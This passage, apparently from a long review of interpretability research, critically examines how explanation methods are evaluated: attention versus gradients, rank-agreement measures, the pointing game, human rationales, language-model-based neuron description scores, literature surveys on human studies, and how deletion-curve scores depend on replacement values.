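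"Attention is not not Explanation" also reports a control that "Attention is not Explanation" lacked, in which the attention weights were made equal and the model was retrained. On one news dataset the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Tests on a task that a model can do almost as well without attention can't show whether attention explains anything, so the paper left the two news datasets out of its later tests.

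Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations, and that attention may offer *an* explanation without being the only one. They conceded that the rival models should make anyone looking for the one faithful explanation cautious. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar middle position by altering the attention weights in trained classifiers. Higher weights tended to have more influence on the prediction, but in many cases gradients predicted that influence better.

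Bastings and Filippova (2020) note in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the dispute mostly concerned small classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, have many attention mechanisms, so neither side's numbers apply directly to them.

### Agreement as evaluation

Jain and Wallace had treated low agreement with other measures as a reason for doubt, but had declined to call those measures ground truth. Other researchers soon treated rising agreement as a sign of success, which in effect made the measures the standard. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) named this practice "agreement as evaluation" and gave examples. In 2020 Mohankumar and colleagues modified a BiLSTM so that its attention correlated better with integrated gradients, and offered this as evidence of greater faithfulness. In the same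 year Abnar and Zuidema showed that their way of tracing attention through a transformer correlated better with the effect of blanking out words.

To see whether any method could serve as that standard, Neely and colleagues compared five attribution methods with one another and with attention, on five text datasets and two models. The attribution methods had an average τ of 0.27 with one another, excluding pairs in which one method is built on the other, and 0.17 with attention. On the transformer, the more complex of the two models, they averaged only 0.11 with one another, so attention could hardly have agreed with all of them.

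Two of the five methods, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, are supposed to approximate the same quantity, but their average τ was 0.28. Grad-SHAP and integrated gradients reached a τ of 0.97 on one dataset with the BiLSTM. Grad-SHAP is based on integrated gradients, so this high figure reflects their shared method and would be just as high if both were wrong.

Neely and colleagues argued that anyone who accepts agreement as a test must conclude that at most one of these methods is near the truth on the transformer. They rejected the test instead, because it assumes one ideal ranking exists. Several rankings might each capture part of what the model does, in which case faithful methods would disagree. They wrote that without a known right answer, a rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar.

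The argument is convincing against using agreement to support a method. But disagreement can still be informative, because two different rankings of the same quantity can't both be right. For this to apply, Sarpong and Commey require both methods to explain the same output in terms of the same input parts, use the same replacement values and the same way of altering the input, and have enough computation for their results to stabilize. A plain gradient map and KernelSHAP, which estimates each part's contribution by removing parts in many combinations, don't meet these conditions because they compute different things. Neither do attention and gradients. Jain and Wallace's correlations therefore show that attention weights are a poor substitute for gradients, which is a narrower finding than their title suggests.

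A year later, the same group's *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) showed heatmaps of one short film review in which most methods highlight roughly the same words, although the average τ is 0.01. As in the four-word example, τ is low because it also counts the order of the unimportant words. In 2021 the group had referred readers to a set of diagnostic tests proposed by other researchers, but in 2022 it recommended first checking whether explanations fit human intuition for the use at hand, with the diagnostic tests as a possible addition. This replaces agreement with plausibility, which is no better as evidence of faithfulness.

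### The disagreement problem

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Hardly any compared the raw scores, which different methods put on different scales. They compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

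Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (inputs in the top *k* of both explanations) / *k*

With *k* = 2, methods A and C above share "dull" but not their second word, so they score 0.5. Rank agreement counts a shared input only if it has the same rank in both methods, and other versions require the same sign.

The scores depended heavily on the kind of data. On news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large patches, while the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when both scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units matters, but the two figures come from different pairs of methods, so the methods could also explain the difference.

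Some of the higher scores mean little because the data has so few inputs. One dataset, on whether defendants are likely to reoffend, has seven inputs, and the main comparison used the top five. Any two sets of five drawn from seven share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average about 0.71.

In a separate online study, 25 people (13 from universities and 12 from industry) saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the pairs that included it, and a simple gradient method in 7% of the pairs that included that. Most of their reasons were not evidence about the particular model: a third concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, another third the fit with the participant's own intuition, and 23% the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

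The paper's best-known figure is that in 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule of thumb to resolve disagreements or did not know how to resolve them. It is based on the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two proposed measuring fidelity to the model. The study supports the claim that this group had no common procedure, but 14 people are too few for the percentage to describe the profession.

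Some recent work uses disagreement more modestly. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, built a display that sets three attribution methods beside the if-then rules extracted from the same model. They don't compute an agreement score. Instead, a conflict prompts the user to investigate and settle it using knowledge of the subject. This way of finding questions avoids the fault that Neely and colleagues identified. But settling the conflict still relies on what an expert finds sensible, and a model may have learned something that an expert would not find sensible.

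### The pointing game

Researchers also have formal measures of how well an explanation matches human expectations. One of the most popular for images is the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. For each object category in a photograph, a method produces a heatmap, and the test looks only at its brightest pixel. If that pixel lies on an object of the right category, as people have outlined it, the result is a hit. The score is

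accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

averaged over categories. Zhang and colleagues allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object.

The pointing game was designed to measure how well heatmaps find objects in crowded scenes. Its designers wanted to use classifiers to locate objects without training them on locations, and wrote that their goal went beyond explaining a classifier's decision. A human-drawn outline is the correct reference for judging whether a heatmap has located an object.

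Zhang and colleagues also included a control that always pointed at the centre of the picture, and its results show that a high score can mean little. It scored 69.5% on one collection, because photographers tend to put things in the middle, while LRP scored 68.1% with one of the networks. On a harder subset, with small objects and at least one other category present, the control scored 42.6% and LRP 41.3%. The best method with that network scored 78.7% on the full collection and 61.7% on the subset.

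Two examples in the paper show how locating an object differs from explaining a classifier's decision. For the label "father", the heatmap fell mostly on the child, and Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifier had linked fatherhood to the presence of a child. In another picture, the heatmap for "sink" fell on the tap, and they listed this as a failure, since taps and sinks often appear together. The heatmap did fail to locate the sink, but if the classifier recognises sinks by their taps, it correctly showed the basis for the decision, and the pointing game would still penalise it.

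Within two years, the pointing game had become a test of explanations. Petsiuk and colleagues objected to boxes drawn by people but still reported pointing-game scores for RISE "for the sake of completeness". They probably wanted to compare RISE with earlier methods, since they chose versions of two datasets on which those methods had published results. The need for such comparisons can keep researchers using a measure even after they have explained what is wrong with it.

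Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, tested the pointing game on a model that needs no separate explanation. The model classifies handwritten digits by multiplying each pixel's value by a weight and adding up the results, so each product is that pixel's exact contribution. With boxes drawn around the digits, these contributions scored 100% in the pointing game. Wang and Wang then changed the top left pixel's weight for every digit so that this pixel always contributed most. This raised the model's scores for all ten digits by the same amount, so its accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The pointing-game score fell to 0%, although the explanation was still exact.

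If an explanation is supposed to show why one answer beat the others, a good one would leave out a pixel that raises all ten scores equally, since that pixel is no reason for answering "seven" instead of "one". Even then, the pointing game cannot distinguish a faulty explanation from an accurate explanation of an odd model, because it never checks the explanation against the model. Wang and Wang add that an edge detector, which ignores the classifier, would score well.

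### Human rationales and trust ratings

For text, the equivalent of an outline is a rationale, the set of words that a person marks as the reasons for an answer. The ERASER benchmark includes such rationales for each of its tasks. One of its scores is

F1 = 2 × (words that both marked) / (words the explanation marked + words the person marked)

Suppose a person marks "great" and "liked" in the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", and the explanation marks "great" and "movie". The two selections share one word, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2), or 0.5. A second score counts whole phrases and accepts a phrase as a match if the shared words make up at least half of all the words that either the person or the explanation marked.

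DeYoung and colleagues used overlap with human rationales to measure how well explanations match people's reasons, and separate removal scores to measure how faithful the explanations are to the model. Others have been less strict about this distinction. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) files comparisons with annotated explanations under "comparison to ground truth". It warns that annotators differ, and recommends using several and reporting their agreement. But even perfect agreement among annotators would not show that the model used the same reasons.

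Rationales are also a coarse standard. Annotators can usually say whether a word matters, but, as Neely and colleagues point out, they would struggle to rank every word. If two words together make a contradiction, for example, neither is obviously more important.

Rating studies ask people for their opinion of the explanation or the model. In an influential example from the 2017 paper that introduced Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers heatmaps from two image classifiers for pictures that both had classified correctly. One classifier was known to be more accurate, and the researchers wanted to see whether people could tell which from the heatmaps alone. The workers rated which classifier seemed more reliable, from −2 to 2, and the score was the average rating. The more accurate classifier scored 1.27 with the Grad-CAM version and 1.00 with an older kind of heatmap.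 The ratings could at least be compared with a known difference in accuracy, but they could not show that any single heatmap was right.

Without such a fact, a trust rating is hard to interpret. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks on which attention correlates well with other importance measures, and tested whether showing attention to people increased their trust in the model and their reliance on it. They concluded from the results that attention "cannot be used as an explanation". That doesn't follow if an explanation is supposed to be faithful. An accurate heatmap of the husky classifier that relied on snow ought to make people trust the classifier less, so the heatmap would score worse on a test where more trust counts as better.

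### Early warnings

These objections came early. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton argued that researchers used "interpretability" to mean several different things, and in particular conflated transparency, which is understanding how a model works, with explanations produced afterwards. He warned that tuning such explanations to satisfy people's subjective demands may, deliberately or not, produce ones that are plausible but misleading.

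Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), sorted evaluations into three kinds: those with experts doing real tasks, those with lay people doing simplified tasks, and those that use a formal proxy and no people. They considered proxies most appropriate once experiments with people had already validated the kind of model being evaluated. By that standard, a deletion curve or a τ would have needed separate evidence to support it before researchers relied on it.

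Bernease Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) distinguished descriptive explanations, which aim to be accurate about the model, from persuasive ones, which also cater to what users like and find easy to absorb. Researchers who use human evaluation without separating the two may build human biases into the explanations.

The warnings had a clearer effect on how researchers write than on how they test. Wiegreffe and Pinter used Doshi-Velez and Kim's categories to label their own tests as proxies without human evaluation, and by 2020 Jacovi and Goldberg had made the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility hard to ignore. But the 2020 survey of explainable language processing found that 32 of the 50 papers it reviewed had either no standardised evaluation or only an informal one. Some may have been written too early to take the advice,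 so the count does not measure how many ignored it. In 2022 Wang and Wang still described the pointing game as one of the most popular measures of its kind. In 2026 Kathirgamanathan and colleagues cited both Lipton and Doshi-Velez and Kim, and chose an evaluation close to the first of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three categories, with three specialists interpreting explanations on real data.

### Scoring descriptions of features

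Heatmaps and rationales concern the input. Researchers who study a model's internal units face a different problem, because there are far too many units for people to read and describe. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to automate the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They applied it to all 307,200 neurons in one part of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. The procedure has three steps:

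1. **Explain.** GPT-4 reads passages on which the neuron was highly active, with its activity noted beside each token, and writes a short description.
2. **Predict.** GPT-4 receives only the description and some other passages, and predicts the neuron's activity on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. **Correlate.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

Suppose the description is "words for snow" and the passage is "Fresh snow fell overnight". The real activity on the four words is 0, 8, 4 and 0, and the predicted activity is 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.87, even though the description misses the activity on "fell". Doubling every prediction would not change the score, because correlation does not depend on scale.

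This autointerpretability score is a better test than a plausibility rating because a description that sounds right but fits the neuron badly will make poor predictions and score low. Most descriptions scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 neurons had one that scored 0.8 or more.

Unusually for this literature, Bills and colleagues also checked their measure against others. Human raters tended to prefer the descriptions that scored higher. The researchers also replaced a neuron's real activity with the predicted activity and measured how well this preserved the model's output. A score of 1 meant that the output did not change, and 0 meant that the prediction did no better than the neuron's average activity. The two measures rose together, but where the correlation was 0.9, the second measure averaged only about 0.3 for randomly chosen passages and 0.6 for a mixture of random and high-activity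 ones. They kept the correlation as their main score because it was much simpler to compute.

"Language models can explain neurons in language models" (Bills et al., 2023) acknowledges limits to its explanation score. The score concerns only the correlation between text and a neuron's activity on a fixed collection of passages. It does not show what causes the activity, so a description might fail on other kinds of text. Even a good description of when a neuron is active does not explain how the neuron affects the model's output. The paper also suggests that many neurons might have no short description.

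Researchers soon applied the procedure to the features of sparse autoencoders. Simulating every token is expensive, and in 2024 Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper scores in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Two of them, detection and fuzzing, replace the prediction of activity levels with yes-or-no questions. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare both with the original simulation score and a newer one called purity:

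| Score | What the judging model does | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts activity on each token | Correlation with real activity |
| Detection | Says which passages activate the feature | How well it separates active from random passages |
| Fuzzing | Says whether marked tokens fit the description | How well it separates right marks from wrong ones |
| Purity | Grades how well passages fit the description | Whether the best fits have the highest activity |

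Detection and fuzzing results can be reported as an AUC, the chance that the judge ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. A high detection score doesn't show that a description is precise. Suppose a feature is active on five passages about snow, and the judge must tell them from five random ones. The description "snow" would do well, but so would "winter" or even "weather", because random passages are rarely about winter or weather. Fuzzing is a finer test, since the judge has to say whether the marks within a passage are on the right words, but "winter" might still pass if "snow" is the only wintry word in the passage.

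Paulo and colleagues saw a gap in scores that use only the input, because some features are easier to describe by their effect on what the model writes next than by the text that activates them. They also proposed intervention scoring, which changes a feature's activity and tests whether a description predicts the effect on the output. They found that it could account for some features that the other scores missed.

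Researchers use the scores more broadly now than in 2023, when Bills and colleagues scored a description of one neuron. According to van der Ben and colleagues, autointerpretability scores are now the main way to judge whether a sparse autoencoder's features are interpretable, and researchers also use them to compare autoencoder designs. A low score for one feature might mean that the feature responds to several unrelated things, that the explaining model missed the pattern, or that the judging model misread a good description. Averaging over hundreds of features doesn't separate these causes. Van der Ben and colleagues found that choices such as which text to use affected the scores more than the autoencoder's design did. They studied only the scores' reliability and state that they did not evaluate whether the scores capture interpretability.

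## Surveys of papers and practitioners

The papers described so far show that certain practices exist, but not how common they are. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) investigated this by surveying papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A search for titles with words such as "explain" and "interpretable" returned 606 results. Removing tutorials, workshop papers and irrelevant work left 361 papers, 312 of which introduced a new explanation method.

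Of the 312 papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few example explanations that look reasonable. Quantitative evaluation appeared in 58% and a user study in 22%, with some papers including both. About a quarter of the user studies, or roughly 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the field where the model would be used.

Over the period, the share of papers with quantitative evaluation rose slightly and the share with only anecdotes fell, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Earlier reviews had found less evaluation. Nunes and Jannach, for example, reviewed 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 and found that only 21% had any evaluation beyond toy examples. Nauta and colleagues took the difference as a sign of progress, but acknowledged that their choice of conferences might explain part of it.

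"Quantitative evaluation" covers a lot of different things. Nauta and colleagues list which papers used which measure, and their lists give these totals:

| What the papers measured | Papers (of 361) |
|---|---|
| Match with the explanation people expected | 62 |
| Size of the explanation | 39 |
| Change in output as ranked parts are removed or added one by one | 31 |
| Match with a known answer (artificial data or a transparent model) | 25 |
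| Agreement with other explanation methods | 10 |

Twice as many papers measured plausibility as used a deletion curve or its insertion counterpart. More papers reported how long or sparse an explanation was than ran a deletion test, although a short explanation can easily be wrong. Deletion works only for explanations that rank parts of the input, so its share among the papers that could have used it must be higher than 31 in 361. But only three of those 31 papers were among the 25 that checked explanations against a known answer. The other 28 had no known answer with which to test whether the deletion score favoured the right explanation.

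A more recent count comes from Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They collected 617 papers, mostly from 2023 and 2024, from three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, answered twenty yes-or-no questions about what each paper claims. The main results were:

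- 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution.
- 74% compared their work with existing methods.
- 56% claimed to test faithfulness.
- 17% proposed a new evaluation measure.
- 11% included a user study.
- 11% gave a formal mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability.

The papers' topics had also shifted. Feature attribution was the main topic of 18% of the papers, compared with 31% for concept-based explanations (including sparse autoencoders) and 19% for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

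Moshkovitz and colleagues used the language model only to record claims, and state that it might be unable to judge whether a test evaluates faithfulness in a meaningful way. A paper that ran a deletion curve and called it a faithfulness test would presumably count toward the 56%. The figure therefore shows that more than half of these papers present some test as evidence of faithfulness, but not how many of the tests are valid. None of the twenty questions asked whether a paper gave any evidence for the measure it used.

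The low number of formal definitions also needs careful interpretation, because the question concerned interpretability or explainability as a whole. A paper could define its own score precisely, or state exactly what it meant by faithfulness, and still receive a "no".

### Why counts of human studies differ so much

The most quoted number in this area, from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, is much lower than either survey's. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a database of academic papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. A narrower search for signs of testing with people left 253. They read these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested explanations on people, about 0.7% of the original 18,254.

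| Survey | Papers in the denominator | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 matching a keyword search | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three machine learning conferences | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, from twelve conferences | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 237 whose title or abstract hinted at human testing | 54% |

Suh and colleagues' data appear twice because the same 128 papers make up 0.7% of one total and 54% of another. To get 0.7%, they had to assume, without reading them, that the 18,001 papers outside the narrower search had no human study.

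Their search terms make that assumption doubtful. To pass the narrower search, a title or abstract had to contain "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "evaluation", "experiment", "feedback" or "interview". "User study", a standard name for this kind of research, does not match. A paper whose abstract reported "a user study with forty doctors" but contained no matching phrase would have counted as untested, as would a paper that described its study only in the main text.

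Other searches confirm that the number is too low. Peters and Carman, who did search for "user study", found 220 papers that surveyed people about AI explanations, even though their search ended in July 2022 and they excluded studies with five or fewer participants. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers.

Even 607 papers would be only 3.3% of 18,254, so missed studies alone probably don't account for the gap between 0.7% and 22%. The two percentages also cover different kinds of papers. The broad search accepted any paper with "XAI" in its title or abstract, or with a word such as "explainable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning", so it included papers that only apply a standard explanation method to, say, hospital records. Nauta and colleagues' 22% covers only papers that introduced a method,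 and researchers have more reason to test a method they are introducing. The broad search also leaves out work that uses other vocabulary, such as a paper on the "mechanistic interpretability of language models", so the 0.7% is weak evidence about research on circuits and sparse autoencoders.

Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected about 30% or 40%. In the paper they argue that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their explanations on people. This is a fair defence of the general conclusion, because in every count that starts from a broad set of papers, only a minority include human studies, but 0.7% is not a usable estimate of the size of that minority.

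Differences in venue explain the drop between the other two surveys, from 22% in 2014–2020 to 11% a few years later, better than a decline in user studies does. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to 2025 papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a conference on language processing, 19% and 20% included user studies. Nauta and colleagues had included both conferences in their sample. Neither survey covered the main conferences on human–computer interaction, where such studies are more common. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a 2022 review of user studies, searched four of them and repeats an earlier observation that different research communities treat explainable AI differently.

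Counts made by a language model may also be unreliable. Moshkovitz and colleagues hand-checked 25 of the model's answers, chosen at random, and agreed with 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The checks were also spread over twenty questions, about one per question, so they provide almost no evidence about the accuracy of any single percentage.

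Errors matter most for rare practices. Suppose the model gave the wrong answer 12% of the time, whatever the truth. If a share *r* of papers had a user study, the share it reported would be

reported share = 0.88*r* + 0.12(1 − *r*)

If none of the papers had included a user study, this would come to 12%, slightly more than the 11% the model reported. The model can't produce false positives at that rate on every question, because it found speech recognition applications in fewer than 1% of papers. But nobody has measured its error rate on the question about user studies.

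Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that their results are stable, and the share of papers with user studies did stay between 9% and 11% at all six conferences they examined. This is evidence of reliability, but the results would be just as stable, and too low, if the model consistently overlooked studies that a paper mentions only briefly. Nauta and colleagues' human reviewers could also miss studies, because they did not read appendices.

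Even when a paper includes a human study, the study may be poor. Suh and colleagues found that many evaluations only asked participants whether they thought something was explainable, or compared the new method with an obviously worse alternative. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part.

A higher rate of human studies also would not settle whether measures of faithfulness work, because most such studies concern what people understand or prefer. The low rate is more relevant to Doshi-Velez and Kim's advice to run experiments with people before relying on proxies. If human studies are this uncommon, many papers probably use proxies without that support.

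### What researchers report about their own choices

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods, because counting papers shows what researchers published but not the reasons for their choices. The survey asked each person to describe a recent project. About 71% worked at universities and 18% in industry, so the results are more informative about researchers than about companies that deploy AI.

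Participants could give several reasons for choosing their method:

| Reason | People (of 34) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to implement or well documented | 18 | 52.9% |
| Popular | 16 | 47.1% |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 10 | 29.4% |
| Easy for the end user to work with | 8 | 23.5% |

Six more participants cited popularity than rigorous backing, in a small group of volunteers. Even if that ranking holds more widely, choosing a popular method can be sensible, because other people have found the bugs in the software and readers know how to interpret the output. The participants' choices also varied. Within feature attribution, Moshkovitz and colleagues counted 24 mentions of 16 different methods.

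More importantly, these answers are about explanation methods, such as LIME or SHAP, not the measures researchers use to judge them. The survey had no question about why someone had chosen a deletion score over another test. People may well choose measures for similar reasons, but the survey doesn't show that they do.

The survey asked how participants had checked that their explanations were correct, and again allowed more than one answer. Fifteen had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, 13 had run sanity checks suited to their subject, 12 had used a quantitative measure and four had run a user study. Eight had not checked, and five of them expected the explanations to be correct because the explanations matched their expectations. As in Nauta and colleagues' count of papers, the most common check was whether an explanation fits what people already believe, which tests plausibility.

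Fifteen of the 34 also said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 26 said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. An explanation of unknown quality can still help by suggesting an idea that someone then confirms in another way. But 20 participants had wanted explanations to increase trust, and a convincing false explanation can increase trust as much as a true one. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

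They write that practitioners ignore existing measures because these "lack proven relevance to their real-world workflows". This may be right, but the survey does not show it, because it did not ask people why they had not used a measure. Some may never have heard of one, or may have lacked the time.

### Evidence about copying

One way to look for entrenchment is to study how use concentrates over time. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) did this for datasets in 133 research tasks, such as face recognition and image generation, from 2015 to 2020. The data came from a website that catalogues machine learning papers and the datasets they use.

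To measure concentration, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*n* Σⱼ *xⱼ*)

Here *xᵢ* is the number of times papers on a task used dataset *i*, and *n* is the number of datasets. G is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally, and it rises as a few take a larger share. Koch and colleagues multiplied G by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small samples. For example, if papers on a task used four datasets 7, 1, 1 and 1 times, G is 36/80, or 0.45, and the corrected figure is 0.60.

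By 2020, the figure for the median task was also 0.60. After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though the trend was weaker in language processing. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses.

Researchers also often borrowed datasets made for something else. In half of the computer vision tasks, at least 72% of dataset use involved data from another task. In image generation, an extreme case, only about 7% of papers used datasets designed for that task. Researchers similarly borrowed the pointing game, which was originally a test of locating objects.

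Koch and colleagues caution that some concentration is healthy, because researchers have to work with a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good, and some is unavoidable, because large datasets are expensive to make. Borrowing isn't necessarily a mistake either. Their results are therefore consistent with both blind copying and a field converging on its best datasets. Cost would be a weaker excuse for concentrating on a few explanation measures, because a new score takes far less work to create than a new collection of labelled photographs. But the study did not cover explanation measures, so it doesn't show whether their use has become more concentrated.

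RISE's inventors probably reported pointing-game scores so that they could compare their results with earlier ones, and the same need may keep other measures in use. Three-quarters of the papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample made such comparisons, which are easiest to make by reporting the same score as earlier papers. Testing this explanation would require recording how papers justify their measures and respond to criticism, which none of these surveys did.

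Among these surveys, the closest to a test of whether criticism changed practice is a small check by Suh and colleagues. Miller and colleagues had criticised the field in 2017 after finding no empirical testing in any of 23 workshop papers. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues read, 11 cited this critique, and six of those 11 had tested their explanations on people, about the same proportion as in the whole group. Eleven papers are too few to show that the criticism had no effect. The sample would also have missed any researchers who ignored the advice and never mentioned people, because all 253 papers had passed a search for signs of human testing.

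## Mathematical results on what the scores depend on

A deletion score depends on the replacement value as well as on the model and the explanation. A model with two inputs is enough to show this. Suppose it computes

f = 2*a* + *b*

and receives *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, so its output is 5. One explanation ranks *b* as more important and a rival ranks *a* as more important. Removing the inputs in each order gives these results:

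| Replacement values | Removed first | Outputs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | *b* | 5, 2, 0 | 2.25 |
| Zeros | *a* | 5, 3, 0 | 2.75 |
| Averages (*a* = 0, *b* = 2.5) | *b* | 5, 4.5, 2.5 | 4.125 |
| Averages (*a* = 0, *b* = 2.5) | *a* | 5, 3, 2.5 | 3.375 |

Each removal covers half of the horizontal axis, so the area in the top row is ½ × (5 + 2)/2 + ½ × (2 + 0)/2 = 2.25. Smaller areas are better, so the explanation that ranks *b* first scores better than the other with zeros and worse with averages, although the model and the explanations are the same.

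The result reverses because *b* is 3, which is far from zero but close to its average of 2.5, so replacing it with that average changes little. Both results are reasonable. Replacing inputs with zero shows which one adds most to the output, while replacing them with their averages shows which one makes this case differ from a typical one.

The same reasoning covers every linear model, meaning one that multiplies each input *xᵢ* by a weight *wᵢ* and adds up the results. Replacing *xᵢ* with *rᵢ* lowers the output by

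*wᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *rᵢ*)

and the best deletion order runs from the largest drop to the smallest. A method gets the best possible score if it ranks inputs by this quantity, using the same replacement values as the test.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Back to the Baseline* for the case where removed inputs are set to zero, so that the drop is *wᵢxᵢ*. In a linear model, four well-known methods rank inputs by *wᵢxᵢ*: gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE, and occlusion, which removes one input at a time. The plain gradient ranks by *wᵢ* alone, so in the example it puts *a* first and scores worse. *Back to the Baseline* also proves that in a linear model the best ranking for deletion is also the best for insertion. The proof supports the suspicion that RISE did well on its inventors' deletion test partly because the method and the test both set inputs to zero, although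 a photograph classifier is not linear.

A companion result in the same paper has its sign reversed. It says that the plain gradient is the best method under a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to inputs. But the noise averages ½, so adding it to an input raises the expected output by *wᵢ*/2, and starting with the smallest weights gives the lowest curve. In the example, the gradient's order gives average outputs of 5, 6 and 6.5, while the opposite order gives 5, 5.5 and 6.5, so the gradient does worst by the paper's own definitions. The broader conclusion still holds, because the best order under added noise depends only on the weights, but when inputs are replaced with zeros it also depends on the input values.

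### Replacement values on ImageNet

Picard and colleagues also tested real networks. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a standard classifier called ResNet50. They tried several replacements for the removed pixels, including zeros, average colours, noise and pixels shuffled from elsewhere in the picture. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the replacement, both for ResNet50 and for a vision transformer, a different type of network.

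Insertion rankings were much more stable on ResNet50. This is evidence of reliability, but Picard and colleagues argue that the rankings were stable because the insertion score depends mostly on out-of-distribution images, which are unlike those the network was trained on. They measured how unusual each partly replaced image was by comparing the network's internal activity on it with the activity on the most similar training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images that were mostly in-distribution.

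Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values. Picard and colleagues therefore think the score favours methods that quickly restore something the network can recognise, whatever the replacement was. This is plausible, but they infer it from where the score accumulates. The 80% figure also depends on the cutoff between ordinary and unusual images, since similarity is a matter of degree.

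They wanted a replacement that removes information without making the image unusual, but none of the existing ones they tried did both. With most of them, the network assigned a class with high confidence even to images made entirely of replacement values. Grey may look empty to a person but can still raise the network's score for a class.

Filling the gap with realistic content has a different problem, because it can make a correct heatmap look wrong. If a classifier relies on snow and the heatmap marks the snow, an image generator asked to fill the marked region will probably paint more snow, and the classifier's score will barely drop. ROAD, which fills gaps with averages of neighbouring pixels, seems open to the same objection.

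Picard and colleagues propose computing a replacement image for each network, chosen so that the activity just before the output layer is as close to zero as possible. This image removed more information than the alternatives did and stayed closer to the training images. That makes it a better replacement by their two criteria, but it doesn't show that deletion scores computed with it rank faithful heatmaps higher. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get more consistent rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that these rankings still depended on the choice of replacement.

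### Which changes the test makes

Even with a fixed replacement value, there may be no ranking that is best throughout the curve. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a network to make heatmaps that score as well as possible on these curves, and state when such a ranking exists. Let *T*ₙ be the set of *n* inputs that best preserves the model's output when everything else is replaced. The condition is

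*T*ₙ ⊂ *T*ₙ₊₁ for every *n*

which means that the best set of each size contains the best smaller set. If this holds, the ranking with the best area also picks out the best set at every size.

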